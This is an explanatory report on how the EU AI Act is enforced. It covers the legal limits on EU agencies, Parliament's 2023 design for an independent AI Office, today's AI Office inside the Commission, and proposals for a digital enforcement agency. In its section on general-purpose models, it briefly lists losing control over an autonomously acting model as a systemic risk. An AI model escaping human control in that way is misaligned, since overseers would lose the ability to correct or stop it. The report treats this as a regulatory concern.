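# The push for a strong, independent EU AI Office or AI agency

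## How EU law is enforced, and who was first meant to enforce the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. While the EU was negotiating it, members of the European Parliament and outside advocates pressed for an independent, well-funded and technically competent body to oversee it. The EU created an AI Office in 2024 but placed it inside the European Commission, and people have argued since then about whether an office there can oversee the Act effectively.

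The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws, manages programmes and in some fields enforces the rules itself. National governments nominate the politicians who lead it, and the European Parliament approves them. Voters directly elect the members of Parliament (MEPs), and the Council of the EU consists of ministers from the 27 member states. Parliament and the Council can amend the Commission's draft, and both must agree before it becomes law.

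Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning products and services that run on AI. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes four levels of risk. Some uses, such as social scoring, are illegal. Providers of high-risk systems must meet detailed standards, systems such as chatbots are subject to transparency rules, and the rest are subject to few rules or none. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into many products.

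### Three ways to enforce EU law

National authorities enforce most EU law, often with a European board to coordinate them. In data protection, for example, each member state has its own regulator, the regulators must cooperate when a case crosses borders, and a board of regulators issues guidance and opinions.

A national regulator tends to know its local companies, and often the sector too. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of banking supervisors, who have long experience of testing the machine-learning models that banks use. Nobody can easily put political pressure on 27 national regulators at once, though a government may find it easy to pressure its own.

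Consistency and speed suffer when enforcement relies on cooperation between member states. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the first draft of the AI Act, describes problems under the E-commerce Directive, a law of 2000 that also relied on such cooperation. Member states had no clear deadlines for answering one another's requests, often failed to respond, and over the years stopped trusting each other to deal with cross-border services. The AI Act has also had a slow start at national level. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and contact points, but according to Marcelin, the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 in March 2026.

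In competition law the Commission investigates and fines companies itself, and it also supervises the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act. A single investigator then decides for the whole EU, and the specialists work in one place. Central enforcement should also be faster, though companies can delay it in court. Amazon and Zalando both disputed their classification as very large platforms, and Novelli and colleagues expect wealthy AI developers to use the same tactic to delay the stricter rules for their models.

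The weak point of this arrangement is its closeness to politics. The institution that opens a case against a foreign company also negotiates trade with that company's government, and it wants European industry to grow. With AI, the tension was there from the start, since the European Commission said in 2021 that it aimed both to promote the uptake of AI and to address its risks.

The remaining possibility is an EU agency, which has its own legal personality, management and budget. One example is the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which helps to supervise financial markets. An agency can apply the rules as uniformly as the Commission can, and it can hire people for one subject and keep them on it. It is also further removed from politics, because the Commission has less control over its daily management. It is unclear how much further, since Novelli and colleagues cite research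 in which most agencies kept strong ties to a "parent" department in the Commission. They favour a hybrid, with a Commission department working alongside one or more agencies.

Agencies are also slow to build. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)421* (2021) scheduled recruitment for the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority from 2023 and its first full year at full strength for 2027, six years after the proposal. ChatGPT was released less than halfway through that period, so AI could change greatly before an AI agency on the same timetable opened.

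### The Meroni doctrine

Even lawmakers who are willing to wait cannot give an agency whatever powers they like. The limit, known as the Meroni doctrine, goes back to a 1958 judgment about scrap metal and is named after the Italian steel company that brought the case.

Patrin (2021), in *Meroni Behind the Scenes*, reconstructed the dispute from the court's archives. Scrap was scarce in the 1950s and imports were expensive, so the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, made all steel companies share the cost of keeping the price down. Its executive, the High Authority, left private-law bodies in Brussels to run the scheme and set the rate that each company paid. Meroni did not pay. When the High Authority ordered it to, the company went to court, complaining that nobody had properly explained the sum and that the scheme was discriminatory. Meroni told the court that the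 big steelmakers controlled the Brussels bodies and were in effect setting a charge on their smaller rivals.

The Court annulled the payment orders. It held that the High Authority could not delegate powers different from those it had received under the treaty, and could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers", whose use a court could check against objective criteria. It could not delegate discretion wide enough to make economic policy. The judges reasoned that the balance of powers between the institutions protected the companies under their authority, and that delegating such discretion would make this protection worthless. *Eroding Meroni* (Simoncini, 2025) adds a 1981 case, Romano, in which the Court refused to let an administrative body with no basis in the treaty adopt acts with the force of law.

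Under a strict reading, these rulings leave an agency little to do except carry out instructions and advise. The EU kept creating agencies anyway, and in 2014 the Court relaxed the doctrine. A 2012 regulation had allowed ESMA to restrict or ban short selling (selling shares one does not yet own, in the hope that the price will fall) when markets were in danger. The United Kingdom, then a member state, sued, arguing that this gave ESMA very wide political discretion.

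The UK lost, for reasons given in the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability that had cross-border implications, and only if national authorities had done nothing or too little. It had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, notify the national authorities and review each measure at least every three months. These limits meant that a court could check how ESMA used the power. The judges also gave weight to the technical expertise the field requires. As for Romano, the EU treaties by then expressly allowed agencies to adopt acts of general application.

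A 2024 judgment makes the law less clear. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, decided to sell Spain's Banco Popular to Banco Santander for one euro, and the Commission approved the decision less than an hour later. Shareholders and creditors argued that the agency had really made the decision and that the Commission's approval was a formality. The Court ruled that the technical and discretionary sides of such a decision are inseparable and that the agency's part is only preparatory, so investors cannot challenge the agency's decision by itself. Simoncini now sees two coexisting models. Under the 2014 ruling, an agency may act alone if the law sets tight conditions, while under the 2024 ruling it must share its assessment with the Commission, which is responsible for the result. The Court has not explained when each applies.

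This is a practical problem for an AI agency. In slides on the short-selling case, Griller described the test as whether a body uses wide discretionary powers in binding acts against third parties. A fine is plainly a binding act, so the result depends on how much discretion the agency uses in imposing it. An agency could probably fine a company for withholding documents, because the breach is easy to define and easy for a court to check. A fine for doing too little to reduce a risk that nobody can measure well would be more open to challenge, because the agency would have to weigh competing aims, which the Court has tended to reserve for the EU institutions.

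Lawmakers could write detailed criteria into the agency's founding law, but criteria for AI go out of date quickly. They could also require the Commission to approve each major decision, but the agency would then lose much of the independence that was the reason for creating it. Meroni therefore restricts how an AI agency can be designed more than it rules one out. It also gives companies grounds to sue, and Simoncini expects more strategic lawsuits of this kind as agencies take on more work.

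### The proposal of April 2021

In its first draft of the AI Act, the Commission proposed no central enforcer. It adopted the enforcement system of EU product safety law, in which national inspectors police products such as toys and machinery after they go on sale.

Each member state would name a national supervisory authority with strong powers on paper. It would have full access to the data a company had used to train and test its system, and could see the source code on a reasoned request. If it found that a system broke the rules, it could order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company did not comply, the authority could ban the system from the national market and would notify the other member states and the Commission. If none of them objected within three months, the measure would stand and the other countries would have to take appropriate restrictive measures too.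 Otherwise, the Commission would have nine months from the original notification to decide whether the measure was justified. The Commission would settle disputes between national authorities but would not investigate companies itself.

The European Artificial Intelligence Board, the predecessor of today's AI Board, was meant to coordinate the national authorities. Its members would be the heads of those authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. It could issue only non-binding opinions and recommendations. The Commission would chair the Board, call its meetings and draw up the agenda, and the Board would need the Commission's consent to adopt its own rules of procedure.

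The European Commission's staffing estimates were small. It thought each member state would need between one and 25 full-time posts, or between 27 and 675 across the EU. At EU level it estimated ten posts, five to support the Board and five for the Data Protection Supervisor, and planned to fill them by moving existing staff.

It is odd that the document describing how cooperation failed under the E-commerce Directive proposes an advisory board as the remedy. The draft did at least set deadlines, which the older law lacked. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) listed the enforcement regime among their concerns in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, within three months of the draft's publication. By November 2022, Parliament's lead negotiators wanted to replace the Board with an independent AI Office, according to Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New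 Office To Enforce The EU’s AI Rulebook*.

### Why general-purpose models changed the argument

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) describe how this caught EU legislators by surprise in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. The 2021 draft of the Act classified AI systems by their intended purpose, so software for screening job applicants fell into one class and a spam filter into another. A model that can do both tasks, and thousands more, has no single purpose to classify it by.

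Legislators responded with rules for the model itself, whatever people later use it for. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* defines a GPAI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The most capable of these models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm. Examples include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and losing control over a model that acts autonomously.

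The law presumes that a GPAI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion calculations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, on grounds such as their capabilities or number of users. Every GPAI provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

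These rules are poorly suited to enforcement by 27 national authorities. When the European Commission wrote its explanation, only a handful of companies made models with systemic risk, and training one cost tens of millions of euros. Such a company typically offers the same model in every member state. If 27 authorities examined it separately, each would need scarce specialists, and they might reach different verdicts. The alternative is for one authority to examine it for all member states, and there is little reason for that authority to be a national one.

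This argument applies only to models. When a hospital or an employer uses an AI system badly, it does so in a particular place, where the regulator may know the sector well, so the case for national enforcement of such uses is as good as it was in 2021. The final Act divides enforcement roughly along this line between models and uses. The argument also doesn't settle which EU-level body is best, since a Commission department and an independent agency would both avoid the 27 parallel examinations.

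### Four tests for an enforcer

People who call for a "strong" AI regulator can mean one with legal independence, wide powers, ample resources or technical skill. A regulator is legally independent if the law separates it from the politicians and departments that might want to steer its cases, usually by giving it its own legal personality, management and budget. Its powers are what the law allows it to do to a company, such as demand documents, test a model, order changes or impose a fine. Its resources are its staff and money. Its technical skill is its staff's ability to do the work, for instance to test a new model and find a danger that its developer missed or played down.

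A body can do well on one of these and badly on another. Under the 2021 draft, a small country's authority could have demanded the source code of any high-risk system on its market, even if it had only one employee to read it. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) points out that the present AI Office enforces the rules on GPAI models for the whole EU, yet has no legal independence and belongs to DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. The paper calls such a body a "quasi-agency".

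## Parliament's proposal for an independent AI Office, 2022–2023

Brando Benifei of Italy and Dragoș Tudorache of Romania led Parliament's work on the AI Act as co-rapporteurs, the MEPs who draft a text and negotiate it with the political groups. In November 2022 they circulated amendments that replaced the advisory Board of the 2021 proposal with an AI Office. PYMNTS reported that the new body would come close to being an EU agency. It would have separate legal personality and its own staff and funding, and it would answer to Parliament and the Council. Today's AI Office has the same name but a different design, so this section calls the earlier body Parliament's proposed Office.

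In this first version, the office's one real power was to settle severe disagreements between national authorities about who should enforce the rules in a case. It would have three months to issue a binding decision. In a supporting role, it would also train national authorities, give opinions on technical standards and on sandboxes (supervised environments for testing new systems), and report each year on how the Act was working.

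### Earlier calls for an agency

MEPs had wanted something similar for years. Parliament's 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* asked the Commission to consider creating an agency for robotics and AI. The agency would mainly have supplied expertise to public authorities, with a "proper budget" and a staff of regulators and outside technical and ethical experts.

Two years later, the European Parliament's resolution *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* went much further. It described an agency that would investigate algorithms when there was reason to suspect a human rights violation, for example after a whistleblower came forward. The agency would also approve or reject proposed uses in sensitive fields such as private health care. MEPs adopted the resolution by 572 votes to 54, but the body they voted for in 2023 had neither power.

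Support for an agency weakened in 2020, when a draft committee report on AI ethics repeated the call for one. *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)*, from Parltrack, a public record of MEPs' work, lists amendments under the name of Axel Voss, a Christian Democrat, to remove the agency and give some of its tasks, such as certifying that a system was ethical, to national authorities. Another MEP, Adrián Vázquez Lázara, preferred to give the work to an existing EU body, according to Parltrack's *134 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2012(INL)*. The final resolution, the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), left coordination to the Commission or to EU bodies yet to be named. Benifei and Tudorache were therefore reviving an idea that Parliament had dropped two years earlier.

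### The text of June 2023

After a meeting in February 2023, Parliament's co-rapporteurs cut back the proposed AI Office's role, possibly because of worries about resources, Bertuzzi (2023) reported in *AI Act*. The Commission would now make the binding decision when national authorities disagreed about a system that broke the rules, while the Office would decide on systems that followed the rules but were still dangerous. Bertuzzi attributed this inconsistency to political bargaining.

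Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amendments, later published in the EU's Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), still contained the inconsistency. The power to make binding decisions survived only in a muddled passage on dangerous systems that follow the rules. One paragraph requires the Office to decide whether a national measure is justified, but the next requires the Commission to communicate "its decision".

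The text was much stronger on legal independence. Parliament's proposed Office would be an independent EU body with legal personality, based in Brussels. Each of the 27 national supervisory authorities would have one vote on its management board. The Commission, the European Data Protection Supervisor, and the EU agencies for cybersecurity and fundamental rights would have seats but no votes. The board would adopt the budget, elect its own chair, and appoint and dismiss the executive director. This would have greatly reduced the Commission's role compared with the 2021 proposal, under which it would have chaired that proposal's Board and written its agenda.

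The executive director would manage the secretariat, which would prepare the draft budget and opinions and carry out the board's decisions. The director could not take instructions from any government or outside body, but would have to attend hearings when Parliament or the Council invited them.

These rules protected the AI Office better from the Commission than from national governments. According to the preamble, member states should provide "strategic direction and control" through the management board. MEPs tried to limit governments' influence by requiring the national authorities to be independent too and forbidding their members to take instructions. The AI Office's independence would still have depended on the independence of the national regulators who voted on its board.

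An advisory forum of outsiders would meet at least four times a year. Its members would come from industry, start-ups, civil society, trade unions, employers and universities, with a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. Europe's three main standards organisations would have permanent seats.

The one-sentence provision on resources required Parliament's proposed Office to be "adequately funded and staffed" but gave no sum or number of posts, so the Office's size would have depended on later budget negotiations.

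Parliament's list of tasks for the Office had 19 points, mostly about advising, monitoring and coordinating. The most demanding concerned foundation models, as what the final Act calls GPAI models were usually known at the time. The Office would hold regular talks with developers about compliance, issue guidelines on what counted as a large training run, keep a record of known runs and report each year on the state of the field. It would also help to develop ways of measuring what models can do. The text provided for an EU pool of experts to help with this technical work. However, nothing on the list allowed the Office's staff to demand documents from a developer who was unwilling to cooperate.

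### Who could investigate and fine companies

Those powers stayed with the national authorities, and MEPs added to them. An authority could inspect high-risk systems without warning, obtain samples and reverse-engineer them. On a reasoned request, it could see the training data it strictly needed, and if every other reasonable check had failed, it could examine the trained model.

National authorities would also issue the fines, except those on the EU's own institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor would impose. MEPs raised the 2021 proposal's maximum fine for a banned practice from €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, to €40 million or 7%. They halved the maximum for most other breaches to €10 million or 2%. Parliament's proposed Office could not issue fines itself, and national authorities would only report theirs to it once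 a year.

The same arrangement applied to foundation models. Under Parliament's text, a national authority would still have investigated the developer and set the fine, even though a single model sold across the EU is the strongest case for a single investigator. The Meroni doctrine would have caused little trouble, because the central body would have made almost no binding decisions.

MEPs seem to have expected that this might not be enough. Two years after the Act began to apply, the Commission would have to assess whether the Office had sufficient powers and resources. After five years, it would have to report on enforcement and, where appropriate, propose changes, including an EU agency. Parliament's proposed Office already had the legal personality, management and budget of an agency, so by "agency" MEPs probably meant a body that could enforce the rules itself.

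### One complaint under both texts

Suppose a company sells recruitment software in Spain, Germany and Poland, and a job applicant in Madrid suspects the software marks down older people. Both texts classify recruitment software as high-risk.

The 2021 proposal gives the applicant no right to complain. She can still write to the Spanish authority, which must examine the software if it has sufficient reason to think the software is a risk. If the authority finds a breach, it orders the company to correct the fault within a reasonable period. If the company refuses, Spain bans the software and notifies the Commission and the other member states. If Germany objects within three months, the Commission has until nine months after the notification to decide whether the ban is justified. In the meantime, the company can go on selling in Germany and Poland.

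Under Parliament's text, the applicant can complain where she lives or works, or where the alleged breach happened. The authority must keep her informed, and she can go to court if she hears nothing for three months. The company normally has no more than 15 working days to correct the fault. Because several countries are involved, the authority of the country "where the infringement took place" leads the case and seeks consensus with the others. That rule does little to settle which authority leads here, since the software was used in all three countries.

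If the Spanish authority suspected a widespread infringement, it could ask the German and Polish authorities to join an investigation. Parliament's proposed Office would coordinate the investigation, but each authority would use its own powers. If Germany objected to the Spanish ban, the Office could mediate, but the Commission would decide, now within three months of the notification. Germany would have the same three months to object, so if it objected on the last day, the Commission would have no time to decide.

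A national authority would impose any fine. For a fault in the training data, the maximum would be €20 million or 4% of turnover, down from €30 million or 6% in the 2021 proposal. The applicant is better off under Parliament's text, mainly because of her new rights and the shorter deadlines. The central body does little for her beyond coordinating and mediating.

### The case for a central body, and the objections

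The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of smaller technology companies, welcomed the November 2022 plan and wanted it to go further. Its paper *The case for an EU AI Agency* argues that AI changes quickly and is hard even for specialists to understand. The alliance therefore wanted to bring experts from the member states together in one body, which could issue binding decisions on technical standards and sandboxes and train national regulators. It compared the plan with the creation of the European Atomic Energy Community and the EU's cybersecurity agency, which it saw as responses to new technologies.

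The alliance also had its members' interests in mind. It feared that the cost of complying with the Act would burden small European companies and leave the EU dependent on AI made elsewhere. It therefore wanted the agency to guide small companies through the rules and help them find funding.

The argument about expertise is good, but it supports a team of specialists inside the Commission just as well. Helping companies find investors is harder to reconcile with independence, because an agency that did so while enforcing the rules would have much the same conflict of interest as the Commission, which both promotes and regulates AI. Parliament's own text had some of this problem, since its preamble gives greater uptake of AI as one reason for creating the body.

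The main objection to an AI agency was its cost. Conservative MEPs had resisted the idea on budgetary grounds, and Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments* adds that member states had resisted it too. DIGITAL SME acknowledged the concern and replied that an agency would be "a critical investment", but it did not estimate the cost or the savings from doing specialist work once instead of separately in 27 member states. In February 2023 the co-rapporteurs cut the proposed body's duties, which was perhaps a more practical reply because it would reduce the money needed.

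A central body might also duplicate the work of national regulators. DIGITAL SME expected it to help them by training their staff. To address the problem in their text, MEPs left investigations and fines to the national authorities and gave them all the votes on the management board. This probably made the plan easier for reluctant governments to accept. It also meant that if the national authorities were slow or short of experts, the central body could advise them but not take over a case.

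The Office would also have taken time to set up. Tudorache told Agence Europe before the June vote that the Act would take one to two years to become fully effective, and that this period would be used to prepare the Office. That was optimistic compared with the timetable for the EU's anti-money-laundering authority. The Office would not investigate companies, so it could have opened with a smaller staff than that authority, but it would still have had to hire people who understood foundation models, and they were scarce.

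### Kai Zenner's views up to 2024

Kai Zenner has been Voss's head of office and digital policy adviser since 2017 and co-led technical agreements during the work on the Act, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *From Brussels to the world*. In 2024, after the negotiations had ended, he criticised how the Act would be enforced, focusing more on complexity and skills than on independence.

Zenner told Sickinghe in *AI Act in progress* that the governance structure was overly complex, and regretted that the negotiators had failed to agree on a "one stop shop". In *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*, a set of slides from the same year, Zenner used the phrase "governance chaos" and counted 65 governance mechanisms at EU level. Zenner expected member states to appoint different kinds of regulator, who would interpret the Act differently, and thought power struggles very likely between the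 new AI bodies and the agencies that already dealt with AI in finance or health products. Zenner also worried about staffing, because AI experts could often earn much more at large technology companies, and told Sickinghe that the lack of people and money could even make the Act fail.

These are reasons to simplify enforcement and pay for expertise, but Zenner did not ask for an independent agency in any of these statements. A one-stop shop can be a Commission department or a national authority that takes the lead for everyone. Another agency might even have made the crowding worse.

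By then the European Commission had decided to put the AI Office inside DG CNECT. In Transcend's *4 things to watch for with the EU AI Act’s implementation* (2024), Zenner complained that European administration was slow and "still living in another century", and hoped the new office would have "some experimental space" to try a more modern way of enforcing the law.

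## The AI Office inside the Commission and the dispute over its independence

Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on the AI Act on 8 December 2023 in a trilogue, the closed negotiation in which they settle a law's final text. Parliament had asked for an independent EU body with legal personality but accepted an office inside the Commission. The Act also created a single enforcer that could investigate and fine developers of GPAI models for the whole EU, which Parliament's text had lacked. Because the talks were closed, it is hard to tell whether the negotiators traded the independent body for the single enforcer.

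Less than seven weeks later, the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* created the AI Office as part of DG CNECT. The Decision took effect on 21 February so that preparations could start early. The Office already existed when Parliament and the Council held their final votes on the Act.

### A function of the Commission

The AI Office follows DG CNECT's annual management plan and the Commission's internal procedures. Under the Decision, its officials would come from within DG CNECT. The Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology, would pay for its other staff and its operations.

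Under the Decision, the Office must investigate possible breaches of the rules on GPAI models. It must also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness, so it shares the Commission's double role of promoting and policing AI.

The Act, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* (2024), defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office therefore can't be legally independent of the Commission. Its staff investigate and help to prepare decisions, but the Commission makes them, and a company challenging a fine has to sue the Commission.

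### Powers over GPAI developers

The rules for GPAI models began to apply in August 2025, but the Office could only ask developers to cooperate until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how the Office's powers build on one another.

If the Office suspects, for example, that a new model gives real help with making a biological weapon, it can demand the developer's technical documentation and other compliance records under Article 91. If these don't settle the matter, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model after a formal warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The Office can appoint outside experts to run the tests and demand access to the model, including its source code.

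If the danger is real, Article 93 allows the Office to require the developer to reduce it and, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a GPAI developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is half the maximum under the Digital Services Act. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

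The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, and that the Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

### What the AI Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, extended the Office's work from models to many of the systems built on them. The Office is now the only supervisor of an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the GPAI model it is built on. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

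National authorities supervise recruitment software that a start-up builds on another company's model. If the model's developer sells its own recruitment software, the AI Office supervises it instead. In both cases, national authorities supervise unrelated employers that use the software.

The Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can impose the fines the Act sets for AI systems, and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. It can also recover the cost of its work from companies that break the rules. The inspection powers cover systems such as chatbots. The Office still relies on Articles 91 to 93, which the AI Omnibus did not change, to investigate the underlying models.

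National governments kept supervision of some AI systems for their own authorities, even when one company makes both the model and the system. These include AI in products under the EU's listed safety laws, AI in critical infrastructure, AI for the courts, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The Office must obtain a judge's permission for an inspection if national law requires it, but the judge may not question whether the inspection is necessary.

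Governments also softened the Office's duty to act. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, an early Council draft required the Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion, while a later draft only allowed it to. The final law uses the word "may". A national authority with well-founded suspicions can ask the Office to step in. The Office must reply within four months, but it can decline if it gives reasons. Every regulator needs some freedom to choose its cases, but in an office without legal independence, that freedom also makes it easier to drop a case for political reasons.

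The European Parliament and Council promised the Office "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure. This promise is about as vague as Parliament's 2023 wording.

### Comparison with Parliament's design

| | Parliament's proposed Office (2023) | AI Office (from August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Independent EU body with legal personality | Part of DG CNECT, with no legal personality |
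| Leadership | Executive director, answerable to a board of national authorities | Commission officials, working under DG CNECT's management plan |
| Budget | Its own, adopted by the board | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Powers over GPAI developers | Talks, guidelines and monitoring | Information demands, evaluations and corrective measures |
| Fines on GPAI developers | None; national authorities would impose them | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, imposed by the Commission |

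The AI Office that Parliament proposed would have been more independent of the Commission but much weaker. If a developer had refused to hand over its test results, that Office could only have asked again or turned to a national authority. The present Office can demand the results, and the Commission can fine the developer for refusing.

An independent body might have been easier to strengthen later, since it would already have been separate and lawmakers would only have had to add powers. But each new power would have raised the Meroni question again, and governments that disliked the cost of a weak agency would have been unlikely to support a stronger one. It was easier to give the power to fine to the Commission, which already fined companies under other laws.

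### Policing companies and negotiating with their governments

In September 2026, Kai Zenner and the technology and democracy analyst Maria Koomen called on the EU to move enforcement out of the Commission. Zenner's criticism in 2024 had been mostly about complexity and skills. Koomen had already suggested an independent agency in July 2024, in a Euronews (2024) article written with Raegan MacDonald.

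*Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) argues that the Commission has too many conflicting roles. It proposes, enforces and evaluates digital laws, and also negotiates trade and security with the home governments of the companies it polices. Under threat of tariffs, it may delay a case or never open one. Pressure can also come from inside Europe. The Commission needs national governments to support its laws and budget, which gives it a reason to spare the companies they favour.

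*Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) takes its main evidence from competition law and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates how the largest platforms treat competitors and users. It says the Commission delayed its DMA decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after US tariff threats. Citing a press report, it adds that in early 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally ordered the delay of a Google Search fine that the Commission's competition department had already prepared. *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Bertuzzi, 2026) mentions earlier reports that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had lobbied to delay a penalty on Google for fear of upsetting a trade truce with the US.

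These cases suggest that politics can affect when the Commission acts, but it is harder to show that the Commission has enforced less overall. IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, counted documents connected with the DMA and found 3.44 a month in the ten and a half months before Donald Trump's second inauguration and 4.05 a month afterwards, a rise of about 18%. We can't tell from this count whether the Commission postponed or reduced any fines, but it is evidence against the idea that work stopped. The Commission eventually fined Apple and Meta, and Euronews ran Bertuzzi's article alongside a headline about an €890 million fine on Google "despite looming new US tariffs".

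The Brussels economics institute Bruegel shares the worry about political pressure. But in March 2026, its paper *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* found no evidence so far that the Commission had wrongly enforced the DMA, the Digital Services Act or the AI Act. Few cases had reached a decision, and outsiders rarely learn of an investigation that a regulator chose not to open. There was no AI Act enforcement to judge, because the Commission could not yet enforce the GPAI rules.

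Bruegel therefore relies on research about other regulators. It cites Lambert's 2019 study of US banks, in which regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement against banks that lobbied them. Other studies it cites found that independent competition authorities do better work, but that the benefit disappears when their independence is only formal and governments keep some control. Legal personality alone would therefore achieve little for an AI agency of any design.

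Bruegel also uses a simple game to show why an agency could better resist foreign threats. Suppose the EU gains 2 from enforcing its rules against an American company and loses 5 from a trade war. If the Commission believes the US will answer enforcement with tariffs, it expects 2 − 5 = −3 from enforcing and 0 from giving in, so it gives in. If an agency decides, the Commission cannot give in on its behalf. Tariffs, which also hurt the US, would then not stop the case, so the US would have little reason to keep them.

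The game's weak point is its assumption that the US has nobody else to put pressure on. Parliament and the Council could still weaken the law or reduce the agency's powers, and the US could use tariffs to press them to do so. Such a change could happen quickly, since the AI Omnibus went from proposal to adoption in about eight months. An agency would still make it harder for a politician to stop a particular case quietly, though this is a smaller benefit than the one in the game.

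### The plan for a Digital Enforcement Agency

Zenner and Koomen want the EU to begin in 2027 with a Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, modelled on a British body of the same name. It would bring together the existing EU-level bodies for AI, data protection, online platforms, competition and other digital fields, with the AI Board representing AI. These bodies would share information, write joint guidance and discuss cases that fall under several laws. The European Data Protection Supervisor would provide the secretariat, and the Commission would chair the forum without a vote. The forum would have no binding powers, and Zenner and Koomen accept that it could not protect a case from political pressure.

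The larger change would come in the 2028–2034 budget period, when the EU would turn the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), which manages funding programmes for the Commission, into a Digital Enforcement Agency. It would enforce the Digital Services Act, the DMA and the AI Act's GPAI rules, and would take on some data cases if national enforcement had failed. It could investigate, inspect and fine. The Commission would still decide which companies and models fall under the strictest rules.

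Parliament would examine the Commission's candidates for chair, and the Council would appoint one for five years, renewable once. Politicians in office and senior Commission officials could not apply. The agency would have its own budget lines and charge fees to the companies it supervised. About 350 of its 450 to 500 staff would move from the Commission. Unlike Parliament's 2023 design, this one combines legal independence with the power to fine.

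Bertuzzi's summary describes a short-lived forum that gives way to the agency, but in the full paper Zenner and Koomen propose keeping the forum permanently to coordinate the agency with other regulators. The paper's third step is to change the EU treaties to give independent enforcers a firmer legal basis and extend the model to cybersecurity, telecommunications and competition. All 27 member states would have to agree to the change and ratify it, so the nearer steps are the ones worth testing.

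### Would the plan work?

The Commission creates and supervises executive agencies such as HaDEA, and EU law does not let them enforce rules against private companies. HaDEA would therefore have to stop being an executive agency to become an AI regulator. According to the paper's summary, the plan requires "no new EU agency" and no standalone legislative proposal, but according to the main text, the EU would need a founding act and amendments to each law the agency would enforce. Using HaDEA's Brussels offices and administrative systems would save some time, but these are not the difficult part of setting up an AI regulator.

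Part of the difficulty is the Meroni doctrine, which limits how much discretion an agency can have. Zenner and Koomen deal with it by leaving the most political choice, who falls under the rules, to the Commission, and by giving the agency tasks that a court can check. They point to the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, which will supervise and fine financial companies directly. That is a useful precedent for what lawmakers will accept, but only the Court can decide whether such powers are lawful. Bruegel thinks the legal risk is lower for the AI Act than for the DMA, because the AI Act resembles product safety law, but concedes that judging whether a company has done enough about systemic risk may be somewhat subjective. That judgment would be central to the agency's work on the most capable models, and companies would probably challenge it. Zenner and Koomen say their design reduces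 the constitutional tension but does not fully resolve it.

Member states have often resisted central regulators. Ireland has guarded its role as host to most of the big American platforms, Germany has defended the powers of its federal and state authorities, and several governments dislike paying for new EU bodies. This resistance may be softening, since ministers from 13 countries discussed a single EU digital regulator in October 2025, according to Bruegel. Governments have little authority over GPAI models left to lose, because the Commission already has it. They would therefore have less reason to object to an agency for those models alone than to one that could also take data protection cases away from national regulators.

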